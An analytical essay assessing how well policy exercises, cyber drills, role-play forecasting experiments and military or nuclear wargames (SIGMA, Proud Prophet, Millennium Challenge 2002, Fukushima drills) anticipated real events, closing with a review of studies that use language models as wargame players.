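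When Cyber Storm 2020 took place, thousands of organisations already had a Russian back door in their systems. Starting in March 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden it in updates to Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The spies then broke further into a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies, one of which was DHS itself.

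Government monitors did not notice the intrusion. FireEye, a private security company, discovered it in December and chose to make it public, which fits CISA's finding that officials depended on victims to come forward. The government then convened a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the body that manages major cyber incidents. During the exercise, CISA had examined how to convene one, so officials had rehearsed a relevant step, but it is unclear whether this made them any faster.

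In May 2021 criminals used a leaked password to enter an old remote-access account at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Their ransomware reached the company's business computers. Colonial shut down the pipeline because it feared the malware would reach the controls, and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The shutdown lasted five days, and panicking drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east.

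Cyber Storm 2020 had included criminals with ransomware. But a company made the two decisions that mattered, to stop the pipeline and to pay the ransom. RAND's players had considered shutting down infrastructure as a defence. They broadly agreed it would not work, and some doubted anyone could do it in a crisis.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. The company had sent the update to all its customers at once. A gradual release would have limited the damage. Exercise designers knew that attackers could use updates for sabotage and that officials might mistake an accident for an attack, but none of these scenarios was about a mistake by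 a security supplier.

At the end of August 2025, hackers attacked **Jaguar Land Rover**, Britain's largest carmaker, which shut down its systems and stopped production for about five weeks. Thousands of suppliers and dealers lost income from cancelled orders, although they had not been hacked themselves. Analysts estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion. In late September, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company and its suppliers. Cyber Storm VIII had covered ransomware in manufacturing, but players in these exercises did not have to decide whether to rescue a victim's suppliers.

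The table judges each incident against the exercises that came before it. "Partly" means, as before, that the organisers were right only in outline.

| Incident | Attacker | Way in | Spread | Damage | Decision that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 and 2016 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
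| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Yes | Not public | No | Partly | No |

### Did the exercises fix on a single catastrophe?

Sean Lawson, who studies public debate about cybersecurity, argues in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) that the script has treated catastrophe as inevitable for thirty years, that it serves to frighten Congress into acting, and that AI companies have now taken it up. He also points out that the United States has actually been at war with Iran in 2026, and judges that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

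Lawson is largely right about the scale of the imagined damage. RAND, the NSA team, and the designers of Cyber ShockWave and GridEx all imagined attacks on several vital services at once, and often added bombs or soldiers. None of the seven incidents resembled these scenarios.

He is less persuasive if he means that the designers overlooked ordinary threats. RAND's background briefing describes thieves stealing nearly $1.2 billion electronically from a Saudi bank, and Russian gangs whose best hackers work for the intelligence services. In 2016, North Korean hackers tried to steal almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. The designers also understood that attackers could reach a target through its suppliers. But they used theft as background and supplier attacks as a way to cause a disaster, so the players spent their time on war with Iran.

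The choice of players also affected how closely the exercises matched real incidents. People acting as presidential advisers debated air strikes, bank holidays and the president's legal powers. In the real incidents, a company usually made the first important decisions, about whether to disconnect, pay, publish or stop production. Cyber Storm was closer to the real incidents because companies took part as themselves and practised with their own legal and public relations staff.

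### The case for rehearsing rare disasters

An unlikely disaster can still be worth preparing for. Suppose a national cyber catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion. Its expected cost is then $10 billion a year, as much as one NotPetya attack every year.

Thirty years without a catastrophe do little to refute such an estimate. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the probability of getting through thirty years without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%. If the annual chance is 10%, the probability falls to about 4%. The record is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic opinion that RAND listed in 1995, that a few clever people could already cripple the country. It is weaker evidence against the view that a hostile state could do great damage but has had no reason to try, since deterrence would produce the same record.

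This argument justifies an exercise only if it would reduce the damage. Some measures help in both large and small incidents. After earlier GridEx exercises, for example, the electricity industry set up a programme through which companies help one another restore computer systems after a cyberattack. The programme covers companies that serve about 80% of US electricity customers, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx unites electric power industry, government to strengthen energy grid security training*. A debate about whether to retaliate against Iran is much less useful to a company facing a ransom demand. Lawson himself accepts that contingency planning is important.

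The NSA team's success supports a different defence of catastrophe exercises. Its scenario about three hostile states was far-fetched, but the team found real weaknesses in the Pentagon's networks, which the Pentagon could fix whether or not North Korea ever attacked. Live testers might also have found the account that let criminals into Colonial Pipeline. The company believed the account was no longer in use, so its managers would probably not have mentioned it in a discussion. But testers checking the defences of a SolarWinds customer could easily have accepted the tainted Orion updates as genuine, because SolarWinds had signed them with its own valid certificate.

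## Whether players' decisions predict real decisions: nuclear war games and forecasting experiments

The pandemic and cyber exercises provide little evidence about whether players choose as real officials would, because scripts fixed many of the important decisions. Better evidence comes from experiments that let players decide freely in smaller conflicts, such as strikes and takeovers, and then compared their choices with what had happened. Wargames about Vietnam and nuclear war concern much graver decisions, but researchers can check far fewer of those decisions against real events.

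### Kesten Green's experiments

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, compared three methods of predicting what people in a conflict will do. Some students read about a conflict and picked the most likely outcome, a method Green calls unaided judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same task using their expertise. Other students acted out the conflict in the roles of the people involved, and Green treated the result as their forecast. He later called this method simulated interaction.

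All the conflicts were real, but Green disguised most of them and excluded forecasts from people who correctly identified the case. Each conflict's description came with a short list of possible decisions. Role-players read about their own role before reading about the conflict. They then put on name badges and met in groups, usually for an hour or less, with space for private talks. Afterwards each player wrote down the group's decision, or the decision they thought the group would have made with more time.

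In one case, groups of five acted out a nurses' pay dispute, with two players as hospital managers, two as union negotiators and one as a mediator. Groups that had not agreed within 30 minutes had to accept the mediator's help, because the law had required mediation in the real dispute. Of the 22 groups, 18 chose the settlement that the real nurses and managers had reached.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of types that game theorists had said suited their methods. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts. "Chance" is the score expected from random guessing.

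| Conflict | Chance | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players threaten to strike | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants supermarkets to sell its appliances | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One phone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
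| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The averages cover 354 forecasts by students, 101 by game theorists and 105 simulated interactions. Simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally accurate, the probability of this would be 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. Experience did not help the game theorists. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, and those with more experience were right 29% of the time.

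A single simulation was still wrong almost 40% of the time. When Green ran many simulations of each conflict and took the most common outcome, it was correct in seven of the eight cases. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) recommends about ten sessions, half of them with a differently worded description of the conflict. Organisers of policy exercises often run a scenario only once, so they cannot tell whether another group would have made the same choice.

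### Why acting out a conflict may help

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School who began this line of work, argues that people find it hard to think through a series of actions and reactions. Suppose a negotiation has four moves and an expert can predict each one correctly 80% of the time, given the moves before it. The expert will predict the whole sequence correctly only 0.8^4, or about 41%, of the time. Role-players don't have to guess how the other side will reply, because other participants play that side and respond to each move.

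Having a role also changes how people interpret the facts. Armstrong describes an experiment on a legal dispute in which 47 pairs of people learned their roles before reading about the case and 47 pairs learned them afterwards. The two groups reached different outcomes.

Forecasters who thought about the parties' roles without acting them out did little better than chance. For *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 younger students to think about how each party would see a conflict and then predict the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the younger students 33%, compared with the 28% expected from guessing. When other novices acted out the same nine conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

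The 62% figure doesn't apply to the many tabletop exercises in which all the players are on the same side and a script controls the adversary. Clade X and RAND's cyber exercise both worked this way. Their players could discuss what Iran or a terrorist group might do, but no one was playing the adversary and able to surprise them.

It may not apply to conflicts with many parties either. Armstrong expects role-playing to work best when two parties interact, and he gives mock conventions as an example where it had no advantage. Students at Washington and Lee University have held these since 1908 to predict whom an American party will nominate for president. Between 1936 and 1984 the students were right 8 times out of 12, as often as the opinion polls.

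Forecasting from analogies takes less effort than running a simulation and also does fairly well. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to name similar past conflicts and derived forecasts from how those had ended. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts' unaided judgement. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. A planner with access to such experts might therefore get about the same accuracy as a simulation without running one.

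### How far to trust the experiments

Eight conflicts are a small sample, however many people acted them out. The participants also chose from a list of options, and for six of the conflicts Green and his colleagues wrote the list after the conflict had ended. Anyone forecasting a live crisis has to write the list beforehand and may leave out what eventually happens.

Armstrong recognised that researchers may pick cases with surprising endings, which would make experts look worse than they are. Green checked for this by splitting the conflicts into the four that game theorists found easiest and the four they found hardest. Simulated interaction reduced the error by almost the same proportion in both groups. This suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on choosing hard cases, but it doesn't show that the eight conflicts are typical.

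Green also dropped a case about a drug company's board and a dangerous product, in which the game theorists were right 84% of the time and the role-players 76%. Armstrong had pointed out that nobody played the customers or the regulator, so the role-play involved no interaction between opposing parties. This is a sensible reason to exclude the case, but Armstrong gave it after seeing the results. Including the case raises the game theorists' average to about 37% and the role-players' to about 63%, which still leaves a large gap.

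Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, so he tested their judgement more than game theory itself. Only 21 of the 558 people he emailed for the original study returned a forecast. Most of those who explained their refusal said they were too busy, while a few thought game theory did not suit the problems.

A more serious concern is how independent Green's study was of Armstrong, who had supplied three of the eight conflicts and much of the early data. Armstrong explains in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) that he expected reviewers to reject Green's first paper because it challenged existing beliefs. With the editor's permission, he told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong then assessed the study favourably in the same journal.

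Green disclosed all this and urged researchers who believed in game theory to repeat the work. He also argued that the design favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and knew that he would publish their names, whereas many of the students just happened to be in class that day. Other commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on different types of conflict, so Green added the three new cases. In 2005 he wrote that he could find no research comparing these methods other than his own and Armstrong's. The direction of their result is probably right, since the gap is large and appears in every conflict, but other researchers need to confirm the size of the gap.

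Only one of the eight conflicts was close to a war. In the dispute between Iraq and Syria, nine of the ten simulations ended with Syria releasing more water, as it did in reality, and six of the eight game theorists predicted this. With so few forecasts, the difference could easily be chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence that acting out a commercial or labour dispute helps to predict its outcome, but very little evidence about military crises.

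### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

Leaders may also reject an accurate simulation. In about 1999, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of competing generators. Their behavior in the game differed so much from what they expected of the market that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". A manager's memory is weak evidence, but American officials left written records of a similar experience in the 1960s.

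The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of wargames called SIGMA between 1962 and 1967 to explore where deeper US involvement in Vietnam might lead. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. According to an archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the game of 6 to 9 April 1964 had three teams of about 15 players, and the umpires decided the results without fixed rules. The Joint Staff ran a second game that September.

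*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes how, in game after game, the American team tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. As early as 1962, the lesson recorded from the game was that American troops sent to Vietnam would "be there for some time". The 1964 and 1966 reports also warned that a long war would need strong support from Congress and the public.

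The war went much the same way. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 and had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam by 1968, but it could not force North Vietnam to stop fighting. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford University research centre where Schneider works, also says the games accurately predicted the dates when the bombing would start and when Marines would land at Da Nang. If those dates came from the scenario, however, the credit belongs to its writers rather than the players, and the writers worked inside the Pentagon while colleagues were planning these operations.

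The players' choices need to be judged separately from the results of those choices. The American team chose to bomb, as President Johnson later did. The team's choice correctly predicted his, but the prediction was easy because some of the players were advising Johnson about bombing at the time.

The more valuable prediction, that bombing would fail, depended heavily on the umpires. The players representing North Vietnam could choose to keep fighting, but the umpires had to judge how much damage the bombs had done. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and in 1966 the American team and the umpires were still arguing about it. LeMay had identified a real weakness in the method, even though the war supported the umpires' judgement.

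Armstrong cites what is probably one of these games as a successful forecast, relying on an account by the journalist David Halberstam. In that account, officers concluded that limited bombing would fail, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing would be better than either. The war tested only the conclusion about limited bombing. Nobody can know whether the much heavier campaign LeMay wanted would have worked.

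The games did influence some of the officials who took part. John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, both wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In October 1964, Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks despite "a recently played war game that demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". However, Ball had warned against a war in Vietnam since 1961, so the game may have mainly given him a new argument for a view he already held.

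Officials did not refute Ball. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* describes a 42-page paper that William Bundy, the assistant secretary for the region, circulated on 19 October. The paper set out five options, including systematic military pressure on North Vietnam, but did not attempt to answer all of Ball's arguments.

Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to Johnson. McNamara thought the games focused too much on human emotions and too little on rational calculations of damage. McGeorge Bundy, who had played, also dismissed them. The officials who doubted the games generally supported the bombing, and the evidence was weak enough for them to reject, since they could fairly say that the umpires had guessed and that nobody had a record of earlier games whose guesses had proved right.

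### Errors in professional wargames

John Curry, a British historian of wargaming, argues in *Ukraine 2022* (Curry, 2022) that professional wargamers often get the fighting itself wrong. Writing three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he reports that professional games about the coming war had been wrong, since Ukraine did not fall quickly. He had previously interviewed senior Ukrainian officers about the fighting of 2014 and 2015 and concluded that games had misjudged that war too. In a 2020 article, he also identified major errors in Cold War tactical games.

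Curry thinks the designers trust weapon specifications and recent intelligence too much. He imagines a sniper who hits 95% of targets on a firing range, 9% in a realistic exercise and 1% in battle. A designer who uses the firing-range figure will make the armies in the game destroy each other far too fast.

Curry's own game was simpler than the professional ones. He took the speed of advance from historical tables, made fighting in cities slow and assumed Russia would have serious supply problems. His game matched the early pace of the war much better than the professional games did, though he admits this could have been luck. He doesn't name those games or give their predictions, so readers cannot check how many were wrong or by how much. He still considers wargames useful.

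These were mainly errors about combat, not about people's decisions. Every player in Curry's game was on the Russian side, so it could not test how Ukraine's leaders would respond. But the two types of error affect each other. If a game wrongly shows an army collapsing on the second day, a player will consider surrendering when a real president, whose army is holding, would not.

Wargame designers can correct errors about combat when they have records of real battles, but designers of games about nuclear war have no such records. In the 1880s, an American officer, Major Livermore, used figures from the American Civil War and Prussia's recent wars to check the casualty tables in German wargames. *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) explains that the tables usually gave too few casualties, so Livermore adjusted them.

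### Games about nuclear war

During the Cold War, American officials often played war games in which they had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of these games and found that players were reluctant to launch nuclear attacks. They feared retaliation, worried about their country's reputation or thought conventional weapons would work better.

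Ludvik's (2019) review of the study, *Article Review 120*, reports that Pauly examined 26 games held between 1958 and 1972, with both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents, and recorded the reasons players gave for holding back from nuclear use. Players mentioned deterrence in 12 games, the lack of any military need in nine and reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in only three, and the danger of setting a precedent in one. This is evidence against the theory that a moral taboo is the main restraint on leaders, although players may not mention a taboo they all take for granted.

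Ludvik, a Czech security researcher, has two main doubts about Pauly's evidence. The first is that players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons means little unless the scenario gave them a reason to do so. Pauly describes one game only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, nobody would have expected a nuclear attack. The second is that Ludvik could have classified about a quarter of the players' statements differently.

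A game called DETEX provides better evidence because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk. The players on the American side still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. If players refuse to use nuclear weapons even when the design encourages it, the designers' expectations are unlikely to explain the refusal.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes two sets of games at RAND in the early 1950s. Mathematicians quickly launched nuclear weapons in their games, while social scientists showed restraint in theirs. The article attributes the difference to how realistic the games were. Both groups were studying the same problem, so the way a game is built may influence nuclear decisions as much as the events in its scenario.

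Proud Prophet, a Pentagon wargame held in June 1983, is the most famous example of players who did not hold back from using nuclear weapons. According to a 2012 book by Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist who took part, the players followed real American war plans, limited nuclear strikes led to all-out war, and half a billion people died in the first exchanges. Bracken also writes that the defence secretary and the country's top general secretly took part, and that the shock led officials to abandon several ideas about limited nuclear war.

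The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted official report on the game, so the claim that it influenced policy depends mainly on what Bracken remembered almost thirty years later. American policy also changed for other reasons, including a war scare with the Soviet Union that autumn. If the players were following existing war plans, the result is better evidence of the danger of those plans than of what leaders would freely choose.

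Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote about the SIGMA games, also led a team that ran the same crisis game repeatedly, with 580 players in total. Each group played a country's leadership in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a group had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a similar weakness.

Groups that knew about a weakness in their own system did not rush to launch nuclear weapons before they could lose control of them, as some theorists had feared. But some considered giving officers advance permission to launch, or automating the response, and either could lead to an accidental war. Groups that had the cyber weapon became more confident and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

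The organisers of the older nuclear games rarely repeated a scenario exactly, so nobody could tell whether a result came from the situation or from the particular players. Schneider's design solves this problem. Players may be too bold because no one will really die, but they should be about equally bold in every group, so the difference between groups is more reliable than the number of groups that used nuclear weapons. The researchers still have to assume that a cyber weapon would make real leaders overconfident in the same way.

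### Why most nuclear predictions remain untested

No leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945, so someone who predicted restraint in every crisis would have a perfect record without running any games. We also can't use this record to determine which games to believe, just as thirty years without a cyber catastrophe are weak evidence of how likely one is. If leaders used nuclear weapons in 2% of serious crises, the probability of no nuclear use in ten crises would be about 82%. At a 10% rate, it would still be about 35%.

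Wargamers accept this limit. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that people use wargames precisely where there is little real-world data. Their article, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, was prompted by experiments in which language models played out nuclear crises. Although nobody can check a prediction about how such a war would end, evidence could support Schneider's finding about overconfidence without a nuclear war, for example if historians found that leaders with a secret advantage had planned bolder attacks.

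The closest thing to a test is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, had taken part in games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling a few months earlier. During the crisis he said it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are", according to Ludvik. His comment is good evidence that the discussions felt similar, but it doesn't show that anyone in the games had predicted what President Kennedy or the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would do.

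Players also know that nothing they decide will kill anyone. If Rubel is right that this makes them more aggressive, Pauly's evidence of restraint becomes stronger, because officials held back even when an attack would have harmed no one. But officials who play in front of colleagues and superiors may want to appear responsible. Real leaders may be exhausted, frightened or convinced that an attack has already begun, and a few days in a Pentagon conference room cannot reproduce those conditions. The absence of consequences could therefore make players too bold or too cautious, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

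### Expert and non-expert players

The evidence on who should play is mixed. Armstrong cites a 1977 review in which political role-plays gave similar results with experts and novices. Green's experiments support this. When he gave the leading roles in the steel company to students who considered themselves natural leaders or good with numbers, five of eight groups were right, compared with five of nine groups with randomly assigned roles. He also ran the nurses' dispute with two groups who had relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in time, but both correctly predicted how the dispute would end.

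Pauly found, however, that the senior officials in his records were much more cautious about nuclear weapons than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. One explanation is that most people understand pay disputes well enough to act like a union negotiator, but few students know as much about nuclear war as a president's advisers do. The games were not identical, so differences in design may also explain part of the gap.

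If the difference is real, organisers who want to predict what a government would do in a nuclear crisis should not rely on students or members of the public. Officials are the safer choice because their experience makes them more similar to the people who would make the decisions, and some of them, such as McGeorge Bundy, later advised presidents in real crises. That experience doesn't make them accurate forecasters of an adversary, as the naval students in *Role Thinking* showed.

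Even the senior officials who play are usually not the people who would make the real decision. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear attack, and presidents rarely play. Teams of advisers discuss the options and often settle on a compromise, but a president can overrule all of them. In 1965, for example, Johnson ordered the bombing that some SIGMA players had come to doubt.

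## Outcomes that umpires and sponsors ruled out

An exercise can mislead even when its players make realistic decisions, because other people decide what those decisions achieve. The organisers also choose where the scenario starts and which moves are allowed, and a sponsor who cannot accept the outcome may overrule it. The American military did all of these things in one exercise in the summer of 2002.

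### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress had told the armed forces to study how they would fight after 2010. US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, spent two years and $250 million preparing an exercise. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information would let American forces win quickly. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials, reports in *Millennium Challenge* that the exercise involved 13,500 personnel at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites.

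The scenario was set in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the American side, Blue, with 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led 90 people as Red, a Gulf state that resembled Iraq or Iran. Van Riper had also played the adversary the year before this exercise, when controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. This time the command promised him free play, and its chief, General Buck Kernan, said publicly that Red could win.

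The controllers influenced the fight before it began. They skipped the weeks in which Red had planned to lay mines and fire on American ships from merchant vessels, so Blue's fleet reached the Gulf unopposed. Red could use only weapons it might own in 2007, plausibly, while Blue had several that the Pentagon expected to field later. Van Riper (2002) calculated in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that Blue fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than it could have owned, even on an optimistic schedule.

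Blue then sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He had sent his most sensitive orders by courier, which gave Blue little to intercept. Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. In Zenko's account, 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships, sank within about ten minutes.

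Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out a live landing, which had to happen within a 36-hour window. Blue no longer had the fleet it needed, so Kernan told the controllers to refloat the ships.

Van Riper's report gives more detail about this ruling. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the damage, and his list of losses included major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers allowed only four losses, none in either category. According to Van Riper, they worked out how many ships Blue needed to continue and set the losses accordingly. The simulation had also wrongly favoured Red by not letting Blue shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, but when the naval officer removed every hit by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship.

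From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions directly to his chief of staff. Red had to expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and could not fire at the aircraft carrying the live troops. The controllers also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough forces to capture four disputed islands, the controllers told Red to surrender two of them. Blue could not find Red's commander, so the controllers supplied his location every day until the raid in which he was due to die. Van Riper gave up command after six days and stayed on as an adviser.

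Van Riper concluded that the result had been fixed since 31 July at the latest and that the exercise was useful only as training. Joint Forces Command told reporters that it had validated all 11 of its main concepts, but later conceded in its 752-page report that "the end state was scripted" to ensure a Blue victory. The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's report only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

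The organisers had good reasons to refloat the fleet. The live troops had interrupted their normal training to take part, and ending the exercise after a few days would have wasted most of the money spent on it. Dawn reported that senior officers said they had 51 military initiatives to test and that both sides had faced constraints. Zenko also considers the popular version one-sided, since Van Riper already distrusted the concepts and set out to discredit them. Bell said he had learned a great deal from losing his navy. He fended off Red's later attacks and went on to set up at least 20 red teams, which look for weaknesses by thinking like an opponent.

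These reasons justify continuing the exercise but not using the rest of it as evidence that the concepts worked. An Air Force general later said that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Since the controllers had ordered Red to expose those defences, their destruction is very weak evidence of how well stealth works. The command could have recorded the sinking of the fleet as one of the exercise's results, then refloated the ships and treated the landing as a separate training event.

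The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) compares the affair with Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942, when umpires cancelled the sinking of several Japanese carriers to avoid offending senior officers. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle. The game did not match the battle exactly, because the damage in the game came from bombers based on Midway island rather than from American carrier planes, but the cancelled result was still a warning that the carriers were vulnerable.

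### Japan's nuclear drills before Fukushima

Japanese officials ruled out bad outcomes earlier in the process, when they wrote the scenarios for their nuclear drills. After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999, the government began holding regular national drills. In October 2010 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, led the emergency headquarters in a drill that simulated a loss of cooling at the Hamaoka nuclear power plant. The drills followed the official plan, in which officials and experts gather at an "off-site centre" near the damaged plant and a senior vice-minister runs the local response from there.

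On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami flooded its switchboards and backup generators. Three reactors melted down. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) describes the investigations set up by the cabinet, the parliament, a private group and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The parliament's commission, NAIIC, concluded that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented".

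The national drills had not covered a severe accident or a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster. TEPCO's accident plans covered mechanical failures and human error but not earthquakes and tsunamis. Under official safety guidance from 1990, designers did not need to consider a long power loss, on the assumption that engineers would restore power.

In 2010, three years after an earthquake started a fire at a nuclear plant in Niigata prefecture, the prefecture planned a drill in which an earthquake and a nuclear accident happened together. The national regulator advised against it, saying it would cause needless anxiety among residents, so the prefecture replaced the earthquake with heavy snow.

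| What the plans and drills assumed | What happened in 2011 | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers would restore power quickly | Units 1 to 4 had no outside power for more than a week | Workers took batteries from cars to read the instruments |
| Only one reactor would be in trouble, and its neighbours could lend it power | Three reactors melted down | Crews had to divide people and equipment between them |
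| Officials could reach the off-site centre and work there | The centre lost power and most of its phone lines, and had no filters to keep out radioactive dust | Staff abandoned it on 15 March, and the prime minister's office ordered evacuations from Tokyo |
| Data from the plant would feed a computer forecast of the radiation | The power failure cut off the data | Officials drew the evacuation zones as circles around the plant |

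Officials carried out the opening steps of the plan quickly. Four minutes after the earthquake, the government's crisis manager set up an emergency office at the prime minister's office and summoned senior officials from the ministries, according to the government inquiry's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. The serious problems began with the steps that depended on electricity, phones or the off-site centre.

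Better drills would not have kept the sea out of the generators, and the fuel in Unit 1 began to melt within hours. But a drill could have exposed some of the failures. None of Unit 1's operators had ever used its emergency condenser, and managers believed for hours that it was still cooling the reactor when it had almost stopped doing so. If an earlier drill had taken away the control room's instruments, the staff would have had to work out how to check whether the condenser was working. A drill at an off-site centre without power or phones would have been easy to arrange, and would have shown that the government needed a second site.

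### What a fixed assumption hides

An exercise cannot test an assumption that its organisers hold fixed. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers eventually held Blue's victory fixed, although they partly wanted to find out whether Blue would win. In Japan, officials practised coordinating from the off-site centre without asking whether anyone could work in it.

Organisers have to fix some assumptions before an exercise can start. Britain's Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, which gave officials practice at the peak but none at early containment. A fixed assumption does harm when people forget that it was fixed and think the exercise confirmed it. People are more likely to make this mistake after a drill that went well. Japanese officials who had repeatedly used the radiation forecast in drills had some reason to think it would be available in an emergency.

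### Language models as players

Organisers also limit free play because it is slow and expensive. Language models make it much cheaper. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, reports that military organisations already use language models in games where players describe their moves in their own words. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a system in which models can write the scenario, play every role and act as umpire. It completed a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, whereas a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more.

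A model can also play an adversary who responds to the players. Clade X and RAND's cyber exercise had no such adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluated a model in this role in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic.

The speed lets researchers repeat a game many times. Hogan and Brennen ran a border crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each of three combinations of leaders. War broke out once when both leaders were "doves", four times when one was a "hawk" and 14 times when both were. The gap between one and 14 is far too large to be chance, but the gap between one and four could easily be. If having one hawk made no difference, five wars in 40 games would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

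But the instructions almost guaranteed this result. The researchers told each dove to avoid war "at all costs" and told each hawk to pursue its goal even if that meant war. The game shows that the models followed their instructions, but it adds little to our understanding of border disputes. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier comparison of models with national security experts, found that even extreme descriptions of the players made no significant difference. The wording of a prompt may therefore matter more than the character it describes.

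Whether AI models use nuclear weapons in a game can depend on its set-up. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play out nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), and they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. League and Dawson expected similar results from their game about two nuclear-armed states in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). But their models set their own goals and avoided war, even after one state, Red, received extra nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

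Panda and Reddie attribute this kind of escalation to training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect that it comes from the objectives designers give the players. They admit that they ran each version only a few times and that their game also differed from Payne's by letting the models write any move, while his models chose from a menu. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English, so he did not vary the language either.

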